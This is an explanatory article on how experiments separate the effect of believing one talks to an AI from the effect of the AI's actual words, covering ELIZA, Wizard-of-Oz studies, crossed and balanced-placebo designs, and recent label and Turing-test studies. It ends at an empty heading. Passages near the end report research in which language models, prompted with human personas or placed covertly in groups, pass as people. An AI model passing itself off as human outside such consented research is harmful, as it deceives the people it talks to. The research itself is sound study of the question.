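# Separating the effect of believing one talks to an AI from the effect of what the AI says

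## What is the difference between what an AI says and who people think is speaking?

People who talk to a chatbot respond both to its words and to their belief about who or what wrote them. In daily life the two come together, but experiments in psychology, communication research and human-computer interaction try to separate them. Suppose two people write to a support service after losing a job, and both get the same reply: "You gave that place six years. Of course you feel let down." The service tells one that a volunteer wrote it and the other that an AI did.

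Both readers get the same wording, tone and quality of advice, but their reactions may still differ. The first reader may feel that somebody took the trouble to write. The second may value the same sentence less because nobody put any effort into it, or may be relieved that no stranger now knows about the job. One may write back at length while the other closes the window. They may also react in the same way. Studying the reply can't show whether their reactions differ, because both readers received the same one.

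The *actual source* is the human or AI that produced the words. The *label* is what the experimenter tells participants about the source, whether true or false. The *believed identity* is what participants think they are talking to. It may differ from the label, as when a reader told that a volunteer wrote the reply suspects a machine, or one told that a machine wrote it pictures an employee typing. Experimenters can therefore choose the label but can't be sure participants will believe it. A *label effect* is the change in an outcome when the label changes and the words stay the same. A *content effect* is the change in an outcome when the words come from a different source and the label stays the same.

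The outcomes also come in two kinds. *Perception measures* are ratings of the speaker or the message, such as trust, warmth and quality. *Influence measures* record changes in the person's beliefs, choices or intentions. A reader could rate the AI's reply as cold and still take its suggestion to phone a friend, so a label effect on one kind of measure is weak evidence of one on the other.

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who talk to humans does not separate the effect of the words from the effect of the belief about who wrote them, because both differ between the groups. A chatbot answers at once, at any hour, and usually at greater length than a volunteer would, and its users know that it is a chatbot. People who turn to a chatbot at two in the morning are also probably not the same sort of people, or not in the same state, as those who ring a helpline. Assigning people at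 random to a chatbot or a human removes only this last problem. The words and the belief still change together, and they may have opposite effects. If the chatbot writes better than a tired volunteer, but readers discount whatever a machine writes, the two could do equally well, and it would look as if neither the words nor the belief mattered.

### ELIZA

The problem dates back to the earliest chatbots. In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a program that held typed conversations in English. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried to match the sentence to a template attached to that keyword. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template that looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". A second rule puts the words between "you" and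 "me" into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

The best-known set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, turning the patient's statements back to the patient. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. People credit their partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum wrote "are the speaker's contribution to the conversation", so users respond partly to things that are not in the text.

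The famous evidence for this is an anecdote from *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976, he concluded from such episodes that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024, who searched the archives for the secretary's identity).

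The anecdote supports a weaker conclusion. The woman who wanted privacy while typing something personal may have had no delusion about the machine, since the person she wanted to leave was her employer. DOCTOR was labelled a machine, but Weizenbaum reports that newcomers were told to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were really talking to one, and never to step out of the role. We therefore don't know what each user believed from one minute to the next. The written record is also imperfect, since Berry and Ciston found several versions of the famous conversation with an unhappy young woman, and signs that someone had tidied it before publication.

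A less famous episode shows the opposite mistake. In *A Turing Test Passed*, the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow describes a vice president at his firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman, who came in one Saturday morning hoping to use the computer for a demonstration. The vice president found a note on the teletype with instructions to type all messages there. He thought Bobrow was typing the replies, which came from a version of ELIZA. Nobody had told him he was talking to a human. He inferred it from the situation, so people can form a belief about who is speaking even without a label.

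Weizenbaum suggested that researchers could lead people to believe that a human at a similar typewriter in another room was producing ELIZA's responses, then degrade the program step by step to find the point at which they stopped believing this. Or researchers could tell people that they were communicating with a machine and ask what the conversation led them to believe about it. He wondered what part the initial instruction played, and he noted that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, so telling these subjects it was a machine had not been enough. He posed these ideas as questions and reported no such experiment in the paper.

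Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret machines and never meant it as a chatbot. Shrager points to Weizenbaum's short 1962 article about a program that played the board game gomoku. In it, Weizenbaum sardonically proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. This measures how observers respond to the program, regardless of how well it plays.

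### The Wizard of Oz

The experiments that researchers did run in those years used a different kind of deception, for practical reasons. In a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, a hidden human produces all or part of what participants take for a machine's output. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, in which an ordinary man behind a curtain works the controls of a terrifying apparition. Researchers used the technique before it had that name. In the 1960s the design researcher Nigel Cross put human operators behind simulated systems for computer-aided design, and in 1971 Erdman and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk the same way. According to Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, it became a formal method in Alphonse Chapanis's communications laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, most likely from an idea of 1975, and people there called it the "experimenter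 in the loop technique". The later name seems to come from a graduate seminar, where someone asked Jeff Kelley, a doctoral student, what would happen if the subject saw the experimenter, and Kelley answered that this was what happened to Dorothy.

In a study first reported in 1981, John Gould and two co-workers at IBM studied how people would use a typewriter that took dictation. No such machine could yet be built, so a skilled typist in another room listened through a microphone and typed what the subject said, and the words appeared on the subject's screen one at a time. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five. At Johns Hopkins, users of a program for managing a checking account "trained" it to recognize their voices by reading standard sentences aloud, while an experimenter next door typed in whatever they said. Kelley used the method to develop a computerized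 calendar. He translated users' requests by hand at first, then did less as the program improved, until it ran without him.

In each of these studies, the researchers wanted to know how people would talk to a machine that did not exist. Participants had to believe the machine was real, because otherwise they would have talked as they do to people, and the engineers would have designed for the wrong kind of speech. The studies were not designed to measure a label effect, and they could not have measured one, because no second group talked to the same typist knowing that the typist was a person.

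Green and Wei-Haas found that passing a person off as a computer takes work. They had 38 students, in ten teams, design a home banking service, and most of the teams tested their designs with a hidden experimenter, or "wizard", at a linked computer. Quick answers were essential to the illusion. The experimenters stored common messages under single keys, and several teams found that two wizards did better than one. When wizard and subject typed at the same moment, their letters interleaved into gibberish on both screens. Some subjects said they sometimes forgot they were not dealing with a real banking system, which implies that they knew it at other times. This suggests that people's beliefs about who is speaking can change during a session, and that a single question at the end may miss the change.

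Experimenters once used a hidden human to stand in for AI that did not yet exist. Language models can now write text that passes for a human's. Experimenters can still put a human behind an AI label, but they can also present AI output as coming from a person (*human-labelled AI*), or keep the text fixed and change only the label. In a crossed design, they assign the actual source and the label independently.

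### Two rival predictions

Well before language models, two schools of thought disagreed about whether the label should matter. The first goes by the slogan "computers are social actors", and its main proponents were Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon, who worked together at Stanford. In *Social and Natural Interfaces* (1997), Nass and Reeves summed up their research as showing that all people expect computers to obey a wide range of social rules. One of the best-known findings is that people who have worked with a computer tutor evaluate it more favorably in its presence than away from it, much as they would spare a human teacher's feelings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), summarizing this work, note that people can do this without being aware of it.

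The claim is that users know they are talking to a computer, but cues such as language and turn-taking trigger habits they learned among people, and these habits operate regardless of what users believe about their partner. If so, the two readers of the supportive message should respond in much the same way, since they receive the same cues.

A sceptic could reply that users who are polite to a computer are really being polite to the person who wrote the program. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by changing only the label. Every participant had an identical interaction with a computer, but the experimenters told one group that they were dealing with the computer and the other that they were dealing with its programmers. If users always have the programmer in mind, the label should make no difference, but it did. Sundar and Nass took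 this as support for the view that people respond to the computer itself. The result does support that view, but it is also a label effect, so it fits poorly with any strong version of the theory in which beliefs about the source have no effect.

A more general weakness is that the politeness finding comes from comparing two ways of questioning computer users, so it can show that people are polite to computers but not that they are as polite to computers as to people. Aharoni and Fridlund ask how our interaction with machines compares with ordinary social dealings. That is the comparison that matters here, and it requires a group of participants who believe they are dealing with a human.

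The rival view, the threshold model of social influence, comes from the psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues, who worked with virtual reality. In that field, an *avatar* is a digital figure controlled by a human, and an *agent* is one controlled by software. According to the model, a figure affects people socially once the strength of their belief that a human mind is behind it and the realism of its behavior together pass a threshold. People who believe that a person controls the figure will respond even if its behavior is unrealistic, while those who believe that software controls it will respond only if its behavior is very realistic. For the two readers, the model predicts that the reply supposedly from the volunteer will have more effect, unless the AI's is lifelike enough to make up for the missing person.

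Blascovich later let the threshold vary. *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010) presents a version of the model with four factors: belief in a mind, realism of communication, the level of the behavior in question, and how much the encounter matters to the person. Flinching when a figure steps too close is automatic and takes very little to provoke, whereas deciding whether to confide in the figure is deliberate and should depend much more on who seems to be there. This version implies that the size of the label effect should differ between responses, so it makes little sense to look for a single size.

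If an experiment with fluent, lifelike text finds no label effect, the result doesn't distinguish between the two views. Nass and Reeves would have expected it, and so would Blascovich, because in his model belief stops mattering when realism is high. A clear label effect with such text would be more informative. It would count against the idea that cues suffice, and it would also mean either that the threshold model is wrong or that text can be fluent without being realistic in the sense the model requires. The two views make clearly different predictions for crude behavior, which was mostly what the technology of the time could offer.

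The main attempt to settle the dispute using existing evidence was *Avatars versus agents* by Fox, Ahn, Janssen and colleagues (2015), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from many experiments. It found that a digital figure had more social influence on participants, on average, when they believed a human controlled it than when they believed a computer did. This favors Blascovich over a strict reading of "computers are social actors", but it doesn't contradict the weaker claim that people respond socially to computers at all.

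It is less clear how far the result applies to chatbots. "Social influence" in this literature covers both ratings of the figure and changes in what people do, so an average of this kind combines measures of perception with measures of influence. The experiments also used figures on screens and in headsets, few of which could have kept up an open conversation for long. *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*, a later review by Nowak and Fox (2018), still drew on both frameworks and concluded that people's responses depend on both who or what they think controls a figure and how realistically it behaves. Nobody could yet properly test the threshold model's exception, an artificial partner whose conversation is as convincing as a person's.

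## How do experiments pull the two effects apart?

Pairing each source with each label gives four possible groups of participants. Let Y(words, label) be the average outcome in the group that receives words from a given source under a given label. The outcome could be anything the experimenter measures, such as a rating of closeness or a change of opinion.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
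| **Human words** | an ordinary exchange between people | a Wizard-of-Oz study |
| **AI words** | human-labelled AI | an ordinary chatbot |

In daily life, people mostly meet the two pairs of label and source in which the label is true. The other two require someone to deceive them. An effect is a difference between groups, so the effects a study can measure depend mainly on which of the four groups it includes.

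### Four designs

A Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a human secretly plays the AI, can test the effect of the label if a second group interacts with the same human and is told it is a human. The difference Y(human words, AI label) − Y(human words, human label) is the label effect for human words.

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, ran such a test with 27 students from introductory computer science courses. Each student had two text-chat sessions of about half an hour on explaining short pieces of Python code, one with a "human tutor" and one with an "AI tutor". The same researcher typed for both. To explain the AI's slow answers, the team told students that the delays were deliberate and gave them time to reflect. When students rated how competent they felt, the median was 10 out of 12 under both labels. When they rated how connected they felt to the tutor, the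 median was 19 out of 24 under the human label and 16 under the AI label. That difference had a p-value of 0.038, above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the team used because they were testing four outcomes. The results suggest that the label may affect how connected students feel to the tutor but not how competent they feel, though 27 students are too few to settle this.

Unlike a fixed text, a hidden human can also write differently depending on which label the student has seen. In the study by Vu and colleagues, the tutor at first knew which role to play in each session. After the tenth student, the tutor became concerned that this knowledge might be affecting the tutoring, so the team switched to a single account called "Tutor" with neutral greetings, which kept the tutor from knowing the label. The team compared the tutor's language before and after the switch and found no clear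 difference, but with only ten students before the switch, the comparison could easily have missed a small one.

Researchers can also compare AI text labelled as human with human text under the same label. The difference Y(AI words, human label) − Y(human words, human label) is the content effect under a human label. It applies directly to deception, such as when a swindler has a chatbot write love letters. It is a poor guide to how the same text would do coming from a chatbot that discloses it is an AI, because nobody in the experiment sees an AI label. Leaving the label off doesn't solve this, because readers then guess the source, much as the vice president did when he mistook ELIZA for Bobrow.

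The simplest design keeps the text the same and changes only the label. In the survey experiment *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The experimenters told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Any systematic difference between the groups would have come from the label, but the experimenters found no significant difference. Without the unlabeled group, a gap between the two labels could mean either that readers discount messages labeled as AI or that they give extra credit to those labeled as human.

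An experiment that only swaps the labels on one text cannot show how readers would have responded to a text from the other source. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) make this point about research on artificial faces in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. Studies that change only the label cannot show whether people also respond differently to AI-generated and real faces, while those that change only the picture do not control what viewers believe about it. Using only human-written texts also makes every AI label false and every human label true, so a reaction to the AI label could be a reaction to a label that doesn't fit the text.

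A crossed design removes these ambiguities by running all four groups. Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces marked "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Brain responses varied with the label but did not differ between AI-generated and real faces. An early response was larger for labelled faces than for unlabelled ones, whether or not the label was true. A later response, which researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees, was larger for falsely labelled faces than for unlabelled ones. If viewers were reacting to the mismatch between label and face, they must have had some sense of which faces were artificial.

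### Told or not told, given or not given

Psychologists who study alcohol faced the same problem half a century ago. People who drink vodka absorb ethanol and also know that they have had a drink, and either could explain what they do next. Miller (1995), in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics*, recalls that the dominant theory then attributed alcoholics' loss of control to an automatic physical reaction to ethanol. In 1973 Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested this by separately varying what drinkers were given and what they were told it was. People who thought they were drinking alcohol drank more, whether or not their drinks contained any, and the alcohol itself made no clear difference.

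Researchers call this the *balanced placebo design*. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* lists its four groups: people who are told they are getting the drug and get it, people who are told they are getting the drug but get a placebo, people who are told they are getting a placebo but get the drug, and people who are told they are getting a placebo and get it. In experiments with text, the actual source corresponds to what people get, and the label corresponds to what they are told. The drug effect is then a content effect, and the expectancy effect is a label effect.

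Researchers run all four groups partly to find out whether the two effects add up. In an ordinary drug trial, they assume that the effects do. Everyone in the trial is told they may get either the drug or a placebo, and the researchers subtract the placebo group's response from the drug group's. If the drug works better in people who are sure they are taking it, this difference will not equal the drug's effect in ordinary use. Comparing unlabeled AI and human texts relies on the same assumption.

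Placebo researchers also use a simpler "half" design, described in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, in which everybody gets a placebo and half the participants are told it is the drug. It is the most common design in current placebo research, partly because researchers don't need approval for a drug study. It is equivalent to the label swap and has the same limitation, since it can't show what the drug does.

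Some studies use only three groups. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* compared three groups of 15 people: one was given alcohol and told so, one was given a soft drink and told so, and one was given a soft drink but told it was alcohol. No group drank alcohol while believing it was a soft drink. Three groups are enough to measure one label effect and one content effect, but they can't show whether the content effect depends on the label. The missing group is also the hardest to run, because people can taste and feel alcohol. Text can also reveal its source, as when a supposed AI makes a typing error and takes a minute to reply, and a label is unlikely to work if participants don't believe it. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* raises the ethical problem that two of the four groups have to be deceived. A crossed experiment on chatbots has to deceive two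 groups as well.

The comparison with alcohol is imperfect because ethanol enters the blood whatever the drinker believes, while words affect readers only through being understood, and how readers understand them depends on who seems to be speaking. For example, a sentence about crying over a breakup reads as a confidence if a fellow student wrote it, but can only be fiction if it is labeled as an AI's. This gives more reason to expect the effects of belief and content to depend on each other with words than with alcohol.

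### Splitting the everyday comparison

Someone who wants to know whether chatbots are better company than people will naturally compare an honest chatbot with an honest person. In the notation above, this comparison is

Y(AI words, AI label) − Y(human words, human label).

To separate the words from the label, add and subtract the result for AI words under a human label:

[Y(AI words, human label) − Y(human words, human label)] + [Y(AI words, AI label) − Y(AI words, human label)].

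The first bracket is the content effect under the human label, and the second is the label effect for words written by an AI. The everyday comparison is therefore the sum of the two. This is true for any four numbers, so it requires no psychological assumption.

There is a second way to split it, using the result for human words under an AI label. The everyday gap is then the label effect for human words plus the content effect under the AI label. The total must come out the same, but the two parts need not. They agree only if the content effect is the same under both labels, and the amount by which it differs is the *interaction*:

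[Y(AI words, AI label) − Y(human words, AI label)] − [Y(AI words, human label) − Y(human words, human label)].

If the interaction is zero, the content effect and the label effect each have a single value. Otherwise each has two, and how much of the everyday gap one attributes to the label depends on whether one changes the label or the content first.

The interaction equals the sum of the averages for the two truthfully labelled groups minus the sum for the two falsely labelled ones. An experimenter who finds an interaction may conclude that the AI label worsens responses to AI text in particular, but the same result would appear if participants sensed that a false label did not fit and reacted to that. The experimenter can't distinguish between these explanations from the four averages alone, so it helps to ask participants what they believed.

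The content effect can also grow under an AI label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions. They could still tell the two apart without labels, so the gap was not only a label effect. The differences between the styles of advice were most visible when the advice carried an AI label, possibly because people read more critically when they think a machine is advising them.

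### A worked example: closeness between strangers

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design to study how strangers become close. The 492 participants, all students at German universities, went through a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer a series of increasingly personal questions. Participants typed an answer to each question and then read their partner's answer. At the end, they showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

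Participants received answers prepared in advance. Kleinert and colleagues had collected the human answers from students in a laboratory, who were asked to spend no more than about 90 seconds on each question, and had picked six of these students at random. For the AI answers, they gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, a one-sentence prompt in February 2024 to invent six typical students aged 25 and answer as each of them. To make the exchange seem live, the experimenters put participants in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds, added random pauses of three to ten seconds and opened the study only between 4 and 9 p.m. They also gave each human partner the name, age, home and field of study of one of the invented students, so that these details could not explain a difference.

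The replies in Kleinert and colleagues' supplement illustrate what "content" means here. One question is when the partner last cried in front of someone else and when alone. The AI's "Anna" cried in front of her mother while telling her about a breakup, and alone over a sad book. The human "Anna" says she generally doesn't cry in front of others and thinks the last time was six or seven months ago. The AI gives a reason every time, whereas several of the humans give only a date.

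The part of the research that crossed source and label had 334 participants and used only personal questions. Average closeness was as follows.

| | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human words** | 3.85 | about 3.69 | about −0.16 |
| **AI words** | 4.48 | about 3.75 | about −0.73 |
| **Content effect** | +0.63 | about +0.06 | |

Kleinert and colleagues report the two averages under the human label and an overall average for each source and each label, but not the two averages under the AI label. The table's figures for the AI label are calculated from the reported averages, so the last digit may be off by one or two.

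The everyday comparison is between 3.75 for the AI known to be an AI and 3.85 for the human known to be human. The difference of −0.10 is too small to distinguish from zero with groups of about 80 people. By the first way of splitting it, this difference combines +0.63 from the AI's words and −0.73 from the label, which nearly cancel out. Someone who had run only these two groups would have missed both effects and concluded that it makes no difference whether one talks to a person or a chatbot.

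The second way splits it into −0.16 from the label and +0.06 from the words, which leaves almost nothing to cancel. The two accounts differ because the interaction is about −0.57, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Working back from the reported test gives a rough 95% interval from −1.4 to +0.2, which includes both no interaction and one twice as large as the estimate. The size of each part is therefore uncertain. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is stronger than this result allows. The AI's advantage was significant under the human label (p = 0.028) and close to zero under the AI label, but the difference between those two advantages was not significant.

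The evidence for the label's average effect is stronger. Across both sources, closeness was 3.72 under the AI label and 4.17 under the human label (p = 0.028), a modest difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Kleinert and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but they had no unlabelled group, so the human label may equally have raised closeness. Across both labels, the AI's words scored 4.11 and the humans' 3.77, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.082).

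Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage under the human label to its greater self-disclosure. They measured self-disclosure with software that calculates the share of words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI partners scored 38.0 and the human partners 32.3, and participants felt closer to partners who scored higher. If self-disclosure explains the advantage, an AI's personal stories about its mother and its breakup should lose most of their value once the reader knows they didn't happen. That is a reason to expect the interaction that the experiment was too small to establish.

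The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the label effect. The experimenters randomly assigned people to AI or human partners, but they did not vary self-disclosure separately, and the AI's answers also differed from the humans' in other ways. The word count is also a crude measure. When asked about a most valuable memory, the AI's "Thomas" recalls climbing Kilimanjaro. Few readers would find that more intimate than the human "Thomas" recalling a visit to his dying grandfather.

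The content effect also depended on the topic. In another part of the research, where everybody saw a human label, some participants answered small-talk questions about ice cream flavours and favourite seasons. Human partners scored higher there (4.33 against 3.82 for the AI), although this difference was not significant by itself (p = 0.091). The change in direction between small talk and personal questions was significant (p = 0.005). So a content effect is specific to the texts and topic tested rather than a fixed property of "AI".

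The label changed how much participants wrote as well as how they felt. Those who thought they were talking to an AI wrote about 182 words in total, compared with 198 for those who thought they were talking to a human. The share of personal words hardly differed. People who wrote more also felt closer to their partner, which led Kleinert and colleagues to suggest that the AI label works by lowering people's motivation to engage. But the correlation would look the same if people wrote less because they felt less close.

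All of these numbers have limits. Each source had only six partners, so the human average depends a good deal on which six students were picked. Those students answered quickly and were not trying to make friends. PaLM 2 was far weaker than current models, so we can't infer from this experiment how large the content effect would be today. The participants were aged 18 to 35, and the researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems, which leaves out many of the people for whom an AI companion might matter most. People also learned from the consent form whether their partner would be an AI, so some who dislike the idea may have left before the experiment began, which would make the label effect look smaller than it is.

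### When the conversation is live

The label could not change the partner's answers in that experiment because they were written in advance. In a live chat, the label affects what users believe and therefore what they write, which can change how the AI answers. By the third or fourth message, two people talking to the same model under different labels may be having different conversations.

There is some evidence that labeling a partner as human or AI can change what people write, and that this can change what the partner's reply means to them. In the tutoring study by Vu and colleagues, 14 of the 27 students reported behaving the same way with both tutors. But nine said they were more sociable with the "human", and eight said they approached the "AI" with direct, specific requests. Seven spelled things out more for the AI because they expected a person to pick up what they left unsaid, while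 three did the opposite and left it to the AI to organize their thoughts. One student greeted the supposed human with "I'm ready for my first problem o captain my captain". The tutor had not expected the joke and kept to the script. The student found the lack of response frustrating, though less so when imagining that the tutor was really an AI.

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models tended to give longer responses to polite prompts. A user who is chattier when they believe they are talking to a human may therefore get fuller answers from the same model.

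This means that the words can no longer be held fixed while the label changes. Let R(label) stand for the replies that the AI ends up giving to people who have seen that label. An experiment that assigns labels at random in live chat then measures the *total effect* of the label:

Y(R(AI label), AI label) − Y(R(human label), human label).

Like the everyday comparison, it splits into two parts:

[Y(R(human label), AI label) − Y(R(human label), human label)] + [Y(R(AI label), AI label) − Y(R(human label), AI label)].

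The first bracket is the *direct effect*, the difference the label makes when the replies stay the same. The second is the *indirect effect*, the difference the label makes by changing the replies. Both brackets contain Y(R(human label), AI label), the outcome for people who think they are talking to an AI but receive the replies it would have given if they had thought it was human. No live chat produces such a group, so a live experiment can measure the total effect but not its two parts.

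Statistical adjustment afterwards doesn't solve this problem, for reasons Fresh and Shin (2026) give in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* They imagine an experiment in which a chatbot is told to be uncivil. A therapist assigned to it calms the exchange down, while an internet troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Both were in the same condition but had very different conversations, because of traits that may also affect the outcome. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of being assigned to a condition, but not the effect of the conversation that follows, which the participant helped to shape. The same applies to labels. A researcher might compare only people who received equally long replies, but someone who drew long replies while believing they were talking to an AI is probably more talkative than most, and talkative people may warm to any partner.

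Scripted replies solve this part of the problem. Fresh and Shin note that an interlocutor who follows a fixed script regardless of what the other person says is an ordinary treatment, like a leaflet or an advertisement. The partner's words are then the same under both labels, but the participant's own words can still differ. People's attitudes can shift in response to what they themselves say, so somebody who writes at length about a treasured memory may feel closer partly because of having written it. In the closeness experiment, participants wrote shorter messages under the AI label, which may have made them feel less close, and the measured label effect would include that difference. To exclude this influence too, experimenters have to let people read without replying, as the readers of the policy message did, but then they are no longer studying a conversation.

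Scripts also remove much of what makes an exchange feel like a conversation. Kleinert and colleagues had to choose questions that needed no follow-up, and none of the scripted partners could refer to what a participant had just said. If people value a human listener mainly for responding to them in particular, a scripted exchange may miss a large part of the label effect.

Which design is better depends on the question. A newspaper that wants to know how readers will react to an "AI-generated" notice on an article needs the direct effect, since the article will be the same with or without the notice. A psychologist who wants to know whether belief alone changes how people take a sentence also needs the direct effect. A company or regulator that wants to know what will happen if a support chat announces that it is an AI needs the total effect, which includes any change in how customers write.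 One effect could even be negative and the other positive. A student who believes they are talking to an AI might find the same explanation less encouraging, but also describe the problem more carefully, get better help and end up more satisfied.

Experimenters can also have all participants believe the same thing about their partner during the conversation, then tell a random half afterwards who the partner was. The label then can't affect what was said. According to Vu and colleagues, Nazaretsky and co-workers did something similar by having students rate written feedback on their work before and after learning its source, and the students rated the AI's feedback lower once they knew, especially for genuineness. But learning afterwards that one has confided in a machine differs from knowing it all along, and some of the drop in such a study may come from annoyance at having been misled.

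## Do participants believe what they are told about their partner?

A label is only an attempt to change what participants believe. It has nothing to change in people who already believe it, and it fails with people who don't accept it. If we treat the believed identity as a yes-or-no matter, we can write

label effect = change in the share who believe × effect of believing.

Suppose that 40% of participants think they are chatting with an AI when told nothing, that an AI label raises this to 90%, and that believing it lowers a person's rating of closeness by one point. The label changes the minds of half the participants, each of whom gives a rating one point lower, so the average falls by half a point. The other half give the same rating with or without the label, because 40% already thought their partner was an AI and 10% never accept it. An experimenter can find the effect of believing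 by dividing the change in the average rating by the change in the share who believe. The result is an average over the people whose minds the label changed, and they may differ from everybody else.

The division is valid only if the label acts solely through belief. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, warn that researchers can't verify this kind of assumption from their data and can't generally guarantee it by design. A banner above a chat window might distract people who don't believe it. A label that mentions an "expert AI model" might make readers think about expertise even if they suspect that a person wrote the text. The division also requires that the label never makes anyone less likely to believe it. For example, someone who had assumed their partner was a person might become suspicious when assured of it.

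### Two null results

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that a prominent AI label changed a chatbot's persuasive effect by 0.06 points on a 100-point scale. But the label barely changed what people believed about their partner. Of those who saw no label, 98% thought they had talked to an AI, compared with 99% of those who saw it.

The chatbot moved attitudes by about 13 points. If believing that it was an AI had eliminated this effect, the label effect would still have been only about 0.13 points, far too small for the experiment to detect. The 90% interval for the label effect ran from −1.97 to 2.08. Dividing by 0.01 gives an interval for the effect of believing of about −200 to +200 on a 100-point scale. The result is good evidence that the label makes little difference to people who already know they are talking to an AI, but it provides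 almost no evidence about whether the belief matters.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a survey experiment on policy messages, also found no significant label effect, but its labels did change beliefs. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human label. Even if everyone who rejected the human label thought an AI had written the message, the share who believed in an AI author would still differ by about 84 percentage points between the two groups. The label effect was −1.04 points (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80). Dividing by 0.84 gives an effect of about −1.2 points for believing that an AI wrote the message, with an interval from about −3.4 to 1.0. The result therefore rules out a large effect of belief, at least for those messages and readers.

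The relation also doesn't account for how sure participants are of their belief. Of the readers who saw no label on the policy message, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Someone who goes from fairly sure to certain that their partner is an AI gives the same answer both times, so a label could affect them without changing the measured share.

### Can people tell an AI from a human?

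How much a label can change people's beliefs about their partner depends on what they would believe without it, and they will believe a false label only if the conversation doesn't contradict it. Experiments based on the Turing test show how well people can identify an AI when they are trying to. In Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the AI as the person half the time.

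Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when its instructions were to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They picked it in 36% of games when its instructions were only to convince the interrogator that it was human, plus some background information. They picked ELIZA in 23%. In a later version with 15-minute chats, interrogators picked the newer GPT-5, playing the same character, in 59% of games.

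The 73% means that interrogators usually found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the particular person beside it, not that three quarters of people would believe a human label on it. Still, these interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, while participants who see a human label usually have less reason for suspicion. The large effect of the instructions suggests that participants may recognize a model when it writes in its usual polished style, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect happened in their study, but may not when the same model plays a character. Playing a character also changes what the model writes, so an experimenter who uses one to make a human label believable is no longer testing the ordinary chatbot.

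In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 participants into groups of three for analytical, creative and ethical tasks, without warning them that some of the groups included one or two AIs. Afterwards participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure. They judged 32% of the AI teammates to be AIs, but also 28% of the human teammates. Someone equally able to tell the two apart, but with no bias towards either answer, would be right about 52% of the time.

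A computer classifier could tell human and AI teammates apart with high accuracy, so the conversations contained enough information to do so. But participants relied on weak cues such as speed, fluency and how scripted a teammate seemed, and knowing more about AI didn't help them. Jones and Bergen likewise found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy, so experimenters can't assume that inexperienced participants will be easier to deceive.

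Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues trusted AI teammates slightly less than human ones on average, at 5.22 against 5.47 on a seven-point scale. But the researchers had instructed about half the AIs to be contrarian. Those scored 4.87, while the supportive ones scored 5.57, slightly above the humans. The lower average therefore seems to reflect how the contrarian AIs behaved, rather than a sense that they were AIs that participants' explicit answers didn't capture.

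Both kinds of false label are therefore possible with current models. People may accept that an AI is a person, and they are also ready to think that a person is an AI. This readiness to suspect an AI is a problem for honest labels too, since some participants who are truthfully told their partner is human will doubt it.

### Asking participants what they believed

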